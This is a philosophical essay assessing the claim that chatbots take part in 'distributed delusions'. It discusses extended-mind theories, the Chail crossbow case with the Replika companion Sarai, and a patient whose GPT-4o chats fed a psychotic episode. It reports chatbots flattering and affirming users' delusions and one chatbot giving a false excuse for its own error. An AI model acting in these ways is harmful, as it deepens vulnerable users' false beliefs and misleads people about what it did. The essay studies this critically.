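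A friend might take sides just as readily, but the friend has probably met the former partner and may remember an evening when the speaker behaved badly.

Following Heersmink, the review *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* describes the self partly as a story that people keep consistent with the help of diaries, photos and other outside resources. It concludes that flawed resources make a person's identity unstable. In the break-up example, however, the wronged partner's sense of self is, if anything, too stable, because nothing in the conversation challenges it.

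### The dual-function argument

Osler's claim that a chatbot is both a tool and an apparent companion is part of a longer argument with four premises and a conclusion.

1. People use chatbots as cognitive artefacts, to remember, plan and work out what they think.
2. They also experience a chatbot as a quasi-Other.
3. People rely on others to confirm what is real.
4. On personal matters, a chatbot generally builds on the user's own account.
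5. A chatbot's agreement can therefore feel like independent confirmation when it is mostly the user's own account coming back.

The second premise depends partly on design, because companies build chatbots to use people's names, remember details about them and keep a consistent personality. Osler thinks users respond by treating the chatbot as a "you", much as they might respond to a fictional character. The strength of this response depends on the conversation, and she accepts that asking for computer code may not feel social at all.

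Osler illustrates the third premise with an annoying ringing noise. She asks her partner whether they can hear it too, because if not, it may be her tinnitus. If someone denied seeing the mug in front of her, she would start to doubt either her own senses or their ability to understand each other. People check their interpretations with others in the same way, for instance after a quarrel with a colleague.

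The Swiss inheritance illustrates the fourth premise. Osler asks Claude how to recover a fortune that she says her mother is hiding in a vault in Switzerland. Claude treats the request as a "difficult family situation" and suggests talking to her mother, researching Swiss law and hiring a lawyer. This advice would be sensible if the fortune existed, but a user who had only suspected that it did would now have a plan for recovering it.

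But in the inheritance example, the chatbot answers the question without saying that the inheritance is real. Answering a question on its own terms is normal. A lawyer might also begin by taking a client's word, but would soon ask to see documents. The example therefore shows a chatbot leaving a belief unchallenged, which is weaker than the explicit agreement in the break-up story. The conclusion follows here only if the user takes the chatbot's cooperation as a sign that it believes the inheritance is real.

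The fourth premise also depends on how companies build chatbots. Osler expects it to remain largely true even if chatbots become more accurate and less sycophantic, because much of private life leaves no electronic record and the records that exist can often be interpreted in several ways. Chatbots that can read a user's email now have some evidence that the user did not write. The emails might include a former partner's side of an argument, or no message from any bank about a vault, but they would still not establish who was to blame for a break-up.

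The conclusion follows from the other three premises, so the first is not strictly needed. It mainly explains why the chatbot's agreement might be so convincing. Osler points out that a chatbot's answers seem authoritative because they draw on a vast amount of human writing, and that the user can return to the written conversation as if it were proof. A cult or a group of conspiracy theorists can also confirm a delusion, but a person has to find such a group and get along with its members, whereas a chatbot is available immediately and tends to agree from the start.

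### How Osler reads the Chail case

Osler's main real-life example is Jaswant Singh Chail, who was 19 at the time. According to *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023), Chail conceived a plan in early 2021 to kill Queen Elizabeth II, mainly to avenge the 1919 Amritsar massacre. He bought a crossbow on 9 November. On 2 December he joined Replika, an app for creating AI companions, and made one called Sarai. Three days later he told it that he was an assassin and asked whether it still loved him. On 13 December he asked whether he was mad or delusional, and Sarai said it did not think so. On 22 December he asked about acting earlier than planned, and it reassured him. On Christmas Eve he wrote that he would die the next day. Sarai replied that it would never let that happen, but agreed that they would be united in death.

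On Christmas morning a police officer came across Chail in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with the crossbow loaded. Chail surrendered and later told police he had already changed his mind, because he remembered Sarai saying that his purpose was to live. Hilliard accepted that this was why he abandoned the plan, and sentenced him to nine years' custody, to begin in hospital.

Osler argues that Chail's delusional thinking was distributed across him and the chatbot, Sarai. Sarai was always on his phone, responded to him personally and gave answers that he seems to have relied on. She suggests that in the past he might have worked out his plans in a journal, which could not have replied. He also kept a journal, in a draft email, where he recorded that Sarai had said his target would be at a castle. This is the clearest sign in the judge's account that he used one of the chatbot's replies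 in his planning.

The sentencing remarks offer less support for the idea that Sarai developed the plan. Osler writes that Sarai helped Chail refine the details, and she quotes it calling his plan "very wise" and Chail "very well trained". She cites the remarks for this exchange, but neither phrase appears in them. Sarai may well have used both phrases, since the judge quoted only extracts from long conversations, but those extracts are mostly reassurance.

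Osler then asks whether Sarai helped turn Chail's beliefs into action. Psychiatrists have long noted that people with delusions often do not act on them. Eugen Bleuler, the Swiss psychiatrist who introduced the term schizophrenia, observed that patients who believed they were generals never tried to behave like generals. Osler suggests, in what she calls speculation, that Sarai's attention and agreement may have made Chail's private beliefs feel shared, and so more real and easier to act on.

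The order of events counts against the strongest version of this claim. Before he used Replika, Chail had applied for military and police jobs to get closer to the royal family, looked for a gun on the dark web, and bought the crossbow. Hilliard found that the idea of killing the Queen came before Chail's mental illness, which began in September at the earliest. At most, Sarai could have strengthened his resolve or affected the timing during the last three weeks.

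Two psychiatrists disagreed about Chail's diagnosis, but both thought the chatbot might have influenced him. Dr Brown, who treated Chail, believed he had been psychotic and said that his loneliness and depression would have made him particularly vulnerable to the chatbot's encouragement. Professor Blackwood, instructed by the prosecution, did not think he had been psychotic but accepted that the supportive chatbot may have reinforced his intentions. Neither could say what Chail would have done without it. The judge did not need to decide that, because his task was to assess Chail's responsibility.

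Chail's case fits poorly with Osler's picture of a chatbot that only affirms, because he changed his mind and gave Sarai's words as his reason for stopping. Osler mentions that Sarai did not want him to die, but leaves out the reason he gave. If his conversations with Sarai were part of how he formed and kept his intention, they were also part of how he gave it up. This is consistent with the framework, since a distributed process can correct an error as well as sustain one.

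### Doubts about "AI psychosis" and shared madness

Journalists often present Chail's story as an early case of "AI psychosis". Nielsen and Osler, writing in May 2026, doubt that the label describes a new disorder. They borrow an old psychiatric distinction between what a delusion is about and what kind of delusion it is. Chatbots are a new subject for delusions, but the kinds of delusion are familiar, such as believing that one has a special mission or is loved by a distant figure. Machines have also featured in delusions for centuries. In 1810 a London doctor described a patient, James Tilly Matthews, who believed that a device called an "air loom" was influencing him.

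Grouping cases by subject could also mislead clinicians. People with schizophrenia and people with Alzheimer's disease may both believe that the neighbours are spying on them, but they need different treatment. The label could stigmatise people who have merely become fond of a chatbot and discourage them from asking for help.

Nielsen and Osler are also wary of the term "AI-induced psychosis", which implies a simple cause. They reason that if chatbots could produce psychosis in people with no existing vulnerability, there should be many more cases, given the enormous number of users. This is a reason to doubt a large effect on people in general, but it does not rule out a serious effect on a few. They do think the provocative name is useful for putting pressure on AI companies. Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"*, use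 it as a descriptive label and say that they are not proposing a diagnosis.

In 1877 the French psychiatrists Charles Lasègue and Jules Falret described *folie à deux* (madness shared by two), in which a person with psychosis passes a delusion to someone close to them. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány and colleagues (2026) apply the term to chatbots and describe a feedback loop in which the user's beliefs and the chatbot's replies strengthen each other over time.

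Nielsen and Osler object that this treats the chatbot as the psychotic partner, although a chatbot cannot be psychotic. The original account also describes the first person as insane and the second as having only absorbed an absurd idea, which understates what may be wrong with the user.

The objection is stronger against the name than against the account. Dohnány and colleagues use words such as "belief" and "delusion" to describe how the system functions, without claiming that a chatbot has a mind. In a loop, neither side has to be the original source. If one did assign the old roles to Osler's second kind of case, the user would pass on the delusion, and the chatbot would be the impressionable partner that repeats it. The feedback loop is close to what Osler describes, but she also claims that the thinking itself is spread over both sides. Researchers can use chat logs to measure whether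 users and chatbots influence each other in this way.

Augustin and colleagues propose a more detailed hypothesis about the process, which they call an "amplification spiral". In it, a chatbot's sycophancy combines with its tendency to mirror the user's language and produce highly personal content. The hypothesis does not depend on any view about where thinking takes place.

### Ontological dissonance

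These accounts all focus on agreement. Brosnahan and Lipińska (2026), in *Speaking to No One*, start instead from the contradiction that a chatbot writes as though someone were there who understands and remembers, when nobody is. They call this conflict about what exists "ontological dissonance".

A false belief can arise in conversation with a chatbot without any emotional attachment. "Hallucinating with AI" gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot to calculate a cryptographic hash, a string of characters that a computer derives from some input. The chatbot gives a wrong answer, then says it was lazy and perhaps confused the result with one in its cache. This explanation is also false, because there is no careless worker behind the error.

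Most people deal with the conflict by treating the chatbot as a tool. Brosnahan and Lipińska think this becomes harder for someone who is lonely or distressed. They explain why using the double bind, a concept that the anthropologist Gregory Bateson and colleagues introduced in 1956. A child is in a double bind when a parent asks for a hug while drawing back. Whether the child accepts or refuses, they go against one of the two messages. Similarly, an attached user who leaves the conversation feels that they are losing a relationship, but to stay they have to set aside what they know about the chatbot.

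A user may explain away a chatbot's statement that it has no feelings by deciding that its makers have forbidden it to admit them. This would explain why disclaimers often fail. On this account, the user and the chatbot share the form of a relationship rather than a belief about the outside world, and the central mistake is about what the chatbot is. The Swiss inheritance would therefore be a side issue for Brosnahan and Lipińska, whereas for Osler it is a typical case.

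Part of Chail's conversation fits their account well. On 18 December he suggested to Sarai that it loved him only because of its programming, and it answered that it was "a robot through and through". The next day it told him that their love was real. Hilliard found that Chail occasionally tested reality in this way but did not accept the results, and that he came to believe he was in contact with an angel through the app. His illness may explain this just as well as the double bind does.

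The end of Chail's case fits less well with Brosnahan and Lipińska's argument that a chatbot's objections do not feel like real opposition because the chatbot has nothing to lose by continuing the conversation. By his own account, Chail stopped because Sarai had told him two weeks earlier that his purpose was to live. Brosnahan and Lipińska's argument is philosophical, like Osler's, and they illustrate it with short exchanges rather than a body of data, so it cannot establish how often chatbots' objections fail.

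### From false beliefs to existential drift

Nielsen and Osler offer an alternative they call existential drift, a gradual change in a person's whole sense of what is real and ordinary. It extends "epistemic drift", a term the psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin and colleagues use for a gradual loss of confidence in shared reality and accepted knowledge. Nielsen and Osler think the earlier concept still puts too much emphasis on beliefs.

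They explain it with the philosopher Edmund Husserl's concept of the lifeworld, the familiar world that people take for granted before they form any opinions about it. A chair looks like something to sit on, and also like something that anyone else in the room could see and use. Husserl held that the world seems objective because other people have their own perspectives on it, which supplement and sometimes correct one's own. A chatbot has no perspective but behaves as if it did. If it keeps affirming one person's way of seeing things, that view may come to feel normal, while the world of other people begins to seem strange or irrelevant.

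As they drift, some users could notice a growing tension between the world they share with the chatbot and the one around them. Others could feel nothing unusual, because the chatbot's apparent understanding would hide the loneliness that normally makes people notice they are losing touch. Members of a cult may drift in a similar way, but they do so together. Nielsen and Osler suggest that a chatbot user may end up in a "self-world" with only one real inhabitant.

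Identifying a distributed delusion means finding a false belief, memory or self-narrative and asking how the person and the chatbot produced it. The idea of existential drift goes beyond this framework because drift need not involve any false belief, and it can persist after someone gives one up. A woman might learn that there is no vault in Switzerland and stop believing in the inheritance, but still feel that only the chatbot understands her life and that her family's objections hardly count.

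Nielsen and Osler distinguish existential drift from psychosis, though they think drift may contribute to psychosis in people who are already vulnerable. They think someone who is only drifting can still see how strange their perspective looks to others, an ability that a psychotic person has lost. They admit that it is difficult to say where severe drift ends and psychosis begins.

The wider concept is also harder to test. Researchers can compare a false belief with the facts, but they would need another way to detect a change in what feels real, especially in people who do not notice it. Nielsen and Osler describe their two forms of drift as speculative and call for more research.

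They also make almost no use of distributed cognition. Existential drift depends on the second and third premises of the dual-function argument, which are that the chatbot acts as a quasi-Other and that people need others to confirm what is real. It does not depend on the chatbot's role as a cognitive artefact, so the later account could be right even if a chatbot never forms part of anyone's thinking.

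## Is the chatbot part of the thinking, or an outside influence?

The central claim of "Hallucinating with AI" requires the chatbot to be part of a person's thinking, although existential drift does not. Osler observes that people can come to rely routinely on a chatbot when they think and remember, and concludes that a delusion formed this way spans the person and the chatbot. Many philosophers would accept the observation but reject the conclusion. Philosophers debated the same step before chatbots, using notebooks and pencils as examples.

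### The coupling-constitution objection

In *The Bounds of Cognition* (2008), Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa use the term "coupling-constitution fallacy" for the mistake of inferring that one thing is part of another because the two are coupled, meaning that they affect each other. In an old-fashioned thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room warms up and switches off the heating, which changes the room's temperature. The strip and the air are coupled, but only the strip bends. In the same way, a chatbot could affect every stage of someone's thinking while all the thinking happened in that person's head.

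Adams and Aizawa also argue that thinking involves representations that have meaning in their own right, and that notebooks and similar objects lack them. The words in Otto's notebook have meaning only because people have agreed how to read them.

A chatbot probably fails this test too. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, who are much more sympathetic to extended cognition, compare generative AI with road signs. A stop sign serves a purpose people gave it, though it doesn't understand English or know anything about cars. An AI system that designed a city's road signs from traffic data would also get its purposes from people, as would its signs.

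If a chatbot's words had meaning in their own right, Adams and Aizawa could reply instead that the chatbot is a second thinker, and that two thinkers can influence each other without sharing a thought. Osler could answer with the example of the married couple who remember a holiday together. But a critic could say that each spouse does their own remembering and only prompts the other.

### Replies from Clark, Menary and Sutton

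Clark replies in *Supersizing the Mind* (2008) that nobody thinks coupling turns a pencil into a thinker. A single brain cell doesn't think either, but it is part of a system that does, and the relevant question is whether an object has become part of such a system. A notebook therefore doesn't need thoughts of its own, but this reply doesn't settle which of the many things a person interacts with belong to the system. Clark needs the conditions that he and Chalmers set out for Otto, such as constant access and automatic trust, to decide that.

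In *Attacking the Bounds of Cognition* (2006), Richard Menary objects that Adams and Aizawa start with a complete thinker and then ask whether an outside object has been added. He starts with the whole activity, such as multiplying two long numbers on paper, where writing down and moving the digits is how someone works out the answer. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms*, a review of these debates, distinguishes this emphasis on bodily manipulation from the view that a tool's functional role makes it part of the mind.

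Menary's account suits some uses of a chatbot better than others. A person who edits a chatbot's draft, asks for another version and combines the two is manipulating text much as the person doing the sum manipulates digits. Someone who asks a chatbot whether they are mad and reads a reassuring answer is closer to taking advice.

Sutton's emphasis on complementarity answers a different objection, that outside aids work nothing like the brain. *Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet* quotes Robert Wilson and Clark on processes whose inner and outer contributions are "highly distinct in nature, yet deeply integrated and complementary". On this view, a chatbot's differences from human memory do not count against its being part of the thinking. But they are not evidence for it either, since an oven also does something that a cook cannot do alone, without being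 part of the cook.

### Embedded and scaffolded thinking

In *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004), Robert Rupert defends an alternative called embedded cognition, the view that thinking depends heavily on a person's surroundings but takes place inside the person. He argues that this view explains the same facts as the extended mind thesis and requires much less change to how psychologists work.

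One of his examples, from memory research, is that people tend to remember words better if they have produced them than if they have only read them. There is no reason to expect notebook entries to show this effect, so a science that counted notebooks as memory would lose some of its generalisations. Clark answers that a creature whose memory worked quite differently from ours could still remember things, and Sutton would expect inner and outer memory to differ.

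Osler's break-up example easily fits an embedded account. A man tells a chatbot his side of the story, reads its sympathetic replies and grows more certain that his former partner was to blame. The next time, he leaves out more of the story. This account includes the feedback and the false confirmation, and only the man does any believing.

Sterelny takes a position between Rupert's and Clark's. In *Minds: Extended or Scaffolded?* (2010), he compares thinking with digestion. Humans have come to depend on cooked food, and a cooking pot does work that the gut would otherwise have to do. Sterelny thinks we learn little by calling the pot part of the stomach, and that it is more useful to ask how people build and maintain such supports, which he calls scaffolding.

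He has also pointed out that other people can tamper with things in a shared space, so it makes sense to be more wary of those things than of one's own memory. This applies well to chatbots, because the company that runs one can change it overnight. The scaffolding view highlights that risk without requiring us to decide where the mind stops.

### Whether degrees avoid the objection

Osler says that distribution is not something "that either is or isn't the case". This could mean several things, and the objection affects each differently.

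She could mean that the connection between person and tool varies in strength. Adams and Aizawa would agree, but would add that even a very strong connection doesn't make the tool part of the person's thinking. She could also mean that a tool can be part of someone's thinking to a greater or lesser degree. This is reasonable, since a person who works in an office one day a week is arguably less a part of the team than someone who is there every day. But Heersmink's dimensions were not designed to measure that degree. A patient may have trusted the same doctor for twenty years, and the doctor may know the patient's history in detail, yet few people would call the doctor part of the patient's mind.

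The third possibility is the modest reading that Hollan and colleagues support, in which "distributed" describes what researchers should study together. It avoids the objection because it makes no claim about the parts of anyone's mind, and Rupert could accept it too.

One possible test comes from the philosophy of biology. In *How to demarcate the boundaries of cognition*, David Kaplan (2012) proposes that something is part of a mechanism if changing it alters what the whole mechanism does, and if setting the whole mechanism to work also changes it. A heart valve passes because damaging it impairs pumping, and pumping makes it open and close. A chatbot would probably pass too. Different replies would change the course of a conversation about a hidden inheritance, and continuing the conversation would change the replies.

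This shows that the chatbot is part of the conversation, which is not in dispute. Adams and Aizawa deny that the conversation is a process of thinking. Kaplan's test can't be applied until it is decided what the whole mechanism is.

Treating distribution as a matter of degree therefore postpones the objection. Osler could avoid it by adopting the modest reading, but she would then have to stop calling AI systems "co-constituents" of our thinking, or explain that she means only that they contribute to it.

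### Should anyone trust a chatbot as Otto trusts his notebook?

Otto accepts what is in his notebook without checking it. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) argue in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that nobody should treat a language model this way, because such models are often confidently wrong. They conclude that a model used well fails Clark and Chalmers's conditions and is "consulted, not extended".

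This is a good argument about careful users, but Osler is writing about people who accept the chatbot's answers automatically. Whether a tool is integrated into someone's thinking depends on how they use it, and Margondai and colleagues themselves regard automatic acceptance as the main way that teams of people and AI go wrong. Together, the two positions have the odd consequence that the chatbot would be part of the thinking of someone who trusts it blindly, but only until that person learned to check its answers.

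Perhaps automatic trust is too strict a condition, since people also doubt their own memories. A man who goes back to check whether he locked the front door is still remembering with his own brain. If a memory can be checked and still be part of the mind, it is hard to see why checking should always exclude a chatbot.

Clark's view of generative AI is broadly positive. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he argues that it is "our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems", and that recognising this should change how we think about the threats and promises of AI. He also recommends what he calls extended cognitive hygiene, which implies that people can be careful about what they let into their thinking. Clark can therefore accept the warning about checking without giving up the idea of the extended mind.

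Margondai and colleagues prefer José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold's 2019 concept of "AI extenders", which does not require automatic trust. Osler describes an AI extender as a system so closely coupled with a person's thinking that removing it would take away an ability the person has gained. Such systems differ from AI that does a job in someone's place. An extender might label a person's experiences to make them easier to recall, pick up a sound the person missed or help interpret other people's emotions. Hernández-Orallo and Vold see possible benefits for people with Alzheimer's disease, along with risks of manipulation, dependence and loss of skill.

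Osler adopts their examples, but treats them as cases of highly distributed cognition rather than extended minds. The concept fits LLM-Otto, who would lose his ability to recall his favourite places without the chatbot. It fits the deluded user less well, because someone who lost a false belief along with the chatbot would not have lost an ability. The definition also doesn't resolve Adams and Aizawa's objection. A short-sighted person who takes off their glasses can no longer read a road sign. This shows that they depend on the glasses, but not whether the glasses are part of their vision.

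### When the notebook writes back

A second difficulty is that notes stay as they were written, while a chatbot produces new text. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo trace the problem to the early literature, which relied on examples of memory, where a good aid does not change. They contrast this with pottery, in which the shape emerges as the potter's hands meet the clay. They write that with generative AI, the clay has begun to shape itself by anticipating the potter's movements.

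Midtended cognition is a proposed new category between what a person intends from within and what a tool adds from outside. It occurs when a generative system's contributions become part of how a person intentionally produces something, and the person keeps some sense of being its author. In the opening example, someone at a conference is trying to describe the philosopher Gilles Deleuze's writing and can't find the word. A colleague suggests "abstruse", and the speaker accepts it and finishes the sentence. The opinion was the speaker's own, although the colleague supplied the word for it.

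Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo describe this kind of integration on two scales. Width is how much context the system takes into account, from the last word typed to everything the person has ever written or read. Depth is how finely the person's and the system's contributions are interwoven. In shallow integration, the two exchange finished products or whole sentences and paragraphs. Deeper integration happens word by word or letter by letter, and the deepest would connect a machine directly to the brain.

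They place midtended cognition in the middle of the depth scale and call the shallow end "conversation". Many current uses of ChatGPT belong there, including ordinary chats. Osler's main cases would also belong there, because Chail and Sarai exchanged complete messages. A chatbot with a long memory would make such a conversation wider but no deeper, as a conversation with a lifelong friend is wider than one with a colleague.

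Some uses would come closer to midtension. Suppose a woman is writing to a lawyer about the fortune she believes her mother has hidden, and her email program suggests completing a sentence with "years of deception". She accepts the phrase and from then on thinks of her childhood that way. Osler does not discuss autocomplete, but it may be a better example of shared authorship than a companion app.

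However, the definition of midtended cognition already requires the system's contributions to "become constitutive" of what the person produces. It gives us a name for such cases, if they exist, but doesn't show that the contributions are more than outside influences. A follower of Rupert could instead describe the letter to the lawyer as a suggestion that the woman adopted.

A chatbot is also hard to classify as a social partner. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, argue that a language model is not an autonomous agent because it does not produce and maintain itself, has no goals of its own, and is not fully the source of its interactions. They call it "a library-that-talks". This fits well with Osler's concept of a quasi-Other.

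### Digital Andy and the question of who is extended

In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) ask whether a language model could have an extended mind. This reverses Osler's question, but their test case illustrates two points that also matter for chatbot users.

They built a system called Digital Andy from 58 of Clark's publications, nearly a million words. When a user asks a question, an app searches this collection for relevant passages and sends them to an OpenAI model along with the question. The passages work rather like Otto's notebook. The standard model gave an answer about the Germanic origins of the name when asked "Who is Otto?" without them, but correctly identified the man with the notebook when it had them.

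But the model also got this right without the passages when the researchers told it to answer as Andy Clark. It had apparently learned about Otto in training, so the outside store was partly redundant. To work out whether this matters, Smart and colleagues imagine that Inga, who remembers the museum's address, looks it up in a notebook anyway. They argue that using the notebook can still count as extended thinking, provided that she relies on what she reads.

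They are more troubled that the app, not the model, decides to search the collection. Otto opens his own notebook, but Digital Andy only receives what the app retrieves. The paper therefore concludes that the model is probably not an extended system, although the authors acknowledge in a footnote that they disagree about how much the problem matters.

By the same standard, an ordinary conversation with a chatbot more likely extends the user's thinking than the chatbot's, because the user starts the exchange and the answer returns to the user and affects what they do. This is less clear when the system searches its own records without being asked, as ChatGPT's memory can. However, Smart and colleagues allow for some delegation. If Otto had a helper who looked things up at his request or anticipated what he needed, the helper might still be part of Otto's extended memory.

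### Does the chatbot's character have a mind?

So far the chatbot has been described as either a tool or an influence. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) defend a third possibility, that a conversation can produce a character with a mind of its own.

They are responding to the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who regards the lasting companion in a chat as an illusion. Birch points out that each reply is a separate event. A data centre in Vancouver might process one step of the conversation, and centres in Virginia and Texas might handle the next two. No single system is present throughout, and only the written record connects the steps.

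Keeling and Street reply that Birch is looking for the character in the wrong place. They argue that it emerges in the conversation, as the user and the model each form expectations about the other and adjust to them, rather than existing inside any model. They compare this with two people playing Dungeons & Dragons, one as a ruthless queen and the other as a bard. Each player needs to keep track of what both characters want.

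They do not think the queen has a mind. The player's own wishes and beliefs explain everything the queen does, as well as what happens when the player steps out of the role. They argue that a chatbot has no player behind the character. The model as a whole has no coherent psychology apart from the characters it produces, so the best way to predict a reply is to ask what the character believes and wants.

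Their title refers to the film *Cast Away*, in which a stranded man called Chuck befriends a volleyball named Wilson. If Chuck's brother joined him on the island, they would have no reason to agree about what Wilson was thinking, because the ball does nothing that could prove either of them wrong. A chatbot's character does respond, so two users who expected it to refuse a request would both have to think again if it complied.

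The argument relies on a theory, associated with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that to have beliefs is to behave in ways others can best predict by attributing beliefs. Keeling and Street leave open whether this theory is true and whether such characters are conscious, and claim only that it is plausible for characters to have minds. A reader who thinks belief requires more than predictable behaviour can accept all their observations and still agree with Birch.

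If they are right, Sarai may have believed, in this limited sense, that Chail was an assassin, and so may have shared his delusion. But Sarai's agreement would still not have been independent, because the user helps to create the character. *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026), a study of chatbots as narrative characters, gives the example of the journalist Kevin Roose, who consistently addressed Bing's chatbot as a person. When he asked who had trained it, it named Alice, Bob and Carol. The study describes a feedback loop in which a chatbot mirrors and magnifies patterns in what the user writes.

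### Whose belief is it?

"Distributed delusion" could mean that the person and the chatbot hold a belief together, or that one person holds a belief that depends on both. Most of the theory behind Osler's paper supports the second meaning. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes Clark's principle that cognition is "organism centered even when it is not organism bound". The belief that the museum is on 53rd Street is Otto's, even if part of it is in his notebook. On this account, Chail's delusion was likewise his own, even if some of it was in the chat.

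Saying that the user and the chatbot held the belief as a pair would require a stronger case. Keeling and Street refuse to count extra minds when two are enough to explain a game, and the same principle should apply here. If the user's beliefs and the chatbot's tendency to agree explain everything that happens, there is no need to posit a further believer made up of both.

The written record of a chat may be the best candidate for a part of a belief that is outside the head. Suppose the woman with the supposed inheritance has worked out a long theory with a chatbot, including the name of a bank and a list of dates. She can't remember most of it, so she looks it up in the chat whenever she writes to her lawyer. She has easy access to the transcript, trusts it and accepted each detail when she first read it. Because the transcript also stays the same, like a notebook, it meets all four conditions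 that Clark and Chalmers discussed, including the one that LLM-Otto's invented museum failed. The chatbot's live replies, which Osler finds more interesting, are harder to treat as a store of beliefs.

### Taking the chatbot away

One way to try to settle the question is to imagine removing the chatbot. Suppose the company closes the woman's account, and she can no longer read the old conversations. She might go on believing in the inheritance for years, or the belief might fade within a few weeks. None of the philosophers discusses this case, so the table shows what seems to follow from their positions.

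| View | The belief stays | The belief fades |
|---|---|---|
| Adams and Aizawa | The chatbot caused a belief that was always in her head | The belief was in her head and has lost something that kept it going |
| Rupert: embedded cognition | Her thinking once relied on the chatbot and no longer does | Her thinking still relied on the chatbot |
| Sterelny: scaffolding | The belief can now stand without its support | The belief still needed its support |
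| Clark: extended mind | Any part of the belief that was in the chat now has a replacement in her memory | Part of the belief may have been in the chat, and she has lost it |
| Osler: degrees of distribution | The delusion formed across both and is now much less distributed | The delusion was still highly distributed |

Every view can accommodate both outcomes. A belief that stays does not refute Osler, because Inga's good memory does not rule out her use of a notebook. Similarly, Heersmink's newcomer eventually manages without the city map, which tells us little about how they found their way at first. Osler is not proved right if the belief fades, since someone who stops going to the gym will lose fitness even though the gym was never part of their body.

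How the belief fades would be more informative. If the woman could no longer name the bank on the day her account closed, she would be in much the same position as Otto without his notebook, which fits the chatbot's role as a cognitive artefact. If she remembered every detail but gradually became less sure of it, she would more likely have lost encouragement than stored information, which fits the chatbot's role as a quasi-Other. Rupert could accept either result without changing his mind, because he can describe the first as losing access to information and the second as losing support.

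In practice, removing the chatbot would also change other things that could affect the belief. She might turn to a different chatbot, start talking to her family again or become distressed at losing a companion.

### Is "hallucinating with AI" a metaphor?

Osler insists that people hallucinate with AI in a literal sense, and that saying so does not attribute human psychological abilities to a machine. Whether she is right depends partly on the word "with". It can literally mean using a tool, as in eating with a fork, or doing something alongside someone who is also doing it, as in eating with a friend.

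The claim that LLM-Otto misremembers with a chatbot is true if it means that he uses the chatbot to recall things and the process goes wrong. Adams and Aizawa, who are critics of the extended mind thesis, could say the same, so the claim does not establish that the chatbot is part of his memory. Osler would have to show that the chatbot partly constitutes his remembering, and her scale of integration does not show this.

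In discussing Chail, Osler writes of hallucinating "*together with*" AI, which suggests that the chatbot is like the friend. But a second party who shares the hallucination would need a mind, and Osler's quasi-Other only seems to have one. Keeling and Street could offer a way to attribute a mind to the chatbot, but Osler wants to avoid that attribution. Without it, "together" describes how the exchange feels to the user. That feeling may be real and have serious effects, but the user and the chatbot are not literally hallucinating together.

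"Hallucinating" is also an imprecise word here, since most of her examples concern belief rather than perception. In her clearest case of false perception, she imagines someone who has taken hallucinogenic drugs and hears knocking that isn't there. The drugs cause that hallucination, and the chatbot's reply could at most make it seem more real. She also imagines faulty smart glasses displaying an image that the wearer mistakes for an object other people can see. This seems more like being fooled by a hologram than like hallucinating, because the glasses do display something.

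### What is left without the framework

Osler tells readers who reject distributed cognition that a chatbot's errors can still change how people see themselves and the world. She adds that the social appeal of chatbots may make some people, such as the lonely, especially likely to rely on them.

Most of her argument still holds. The chatbot's agreement can feel like independent confirmation whether or not the chatbot is part of the user's mind, and a one-sided account of a break-up can still shape the replies that seem to support it. Heersmink's dimensions also remain useful, because a tool someone trusts and uses every day is likely to influence them more than one they rarely open. But a sceptic would have to give up the claim that the false memory belongs to a process spanning Otto and the chatbot, and with it the literal meaning of "distributed delusion".

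The fallback also makes it harder for Osler to show that chatbots are part of anyone's thinking. If her practical conclusions follow just as well from embedded cognition, evidence for those conclusions doesn't support that claim. For example, records of real conversations could show users and chatbots reinforcing each other's statements over many months, but Rupert would expect that too.

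## What case reports and chat logs show

Researchers now have records of real conversations in which users and chatbots built up false beliefs, ranging from one patient's saved chats to logs of nearly 400,000 messages. Whether or not a chatbot is part of anyone's mind, Osler's argument depends on the claim that its replies help to form and sustain a delusion. Researchers can use these records to test that claim.

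### Ms. A and her brother

In the Chail case, the public has seen only the extracts a judge chose to quote. For *You're Not Crazy*, Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) could read the chat logs of their patient, Ms. A, at length. She was a 26-year-old medical professional who understood how language models work. She had diagnoses of depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, and took an antidepressant and the stimulant methylphenidate. She had no history of psychosis or mania.

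Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier. She began using GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, while on call and badly short of sleep. She asked it some mundane questions, but also wanted to know whether her brother had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find. She spent another sleepless night pressing the chatbot to "unlock" information about him, giving it more details and encouraging it to use "magical realism energy".

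The chatbot warned her that it could never replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also produced a long list of the traces he had left online, and told her that emerging "digital resurrection tools" would let her build an AI that sounded like him. As she grew more convinced, it told her, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and believing that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her brother. The delusions cleared with antipsychotic medication, and she went home after seven days.

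The saved chats make it possible to tell Ms. A's contributions from the chatbot's, which her memory alone might not have done. She introduced the idea that her brother had left something behind, and she asked for magical realism. The chatbot supplied the list of traces and claimed that suitable tools existed, which turned a wish into something she could apparently act on. This closely matches Osler's second kind of distributed delusion, in which the user starts the false idea and the chatbot elaborates it. Pierre and colleagues contrast her case with delusions about television or radio, where the technology is only the subject of the delusion. They conclude that ChatGPT played "a facilitating or mediating role" in forming the delusions.

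Three months later Ms. A became psychotic again. Her outpatient psychiatrist had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted her other two drugs. She had gone back to long conversations with ChatGPT, which she named Alfred after Batman's butler and used as a kind of therapist. It now ran on GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". After losing sleep during air travel, she again believed she was in touch with her brother. She also believed ChatGPT was "phishing" her and taking over her phone.

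| | First episode | Second episode |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep loss | Yes, from work and a night of chatting | Yes, from air travel |
| Stimulant | Taking it | Taking it again |
| Antipsychotic | Not taking one | Stopped after the first episode |
| Heavy chatbot use | Yes | Yes |
| Encouragement from the chatbot | Repeated | Largely absent |

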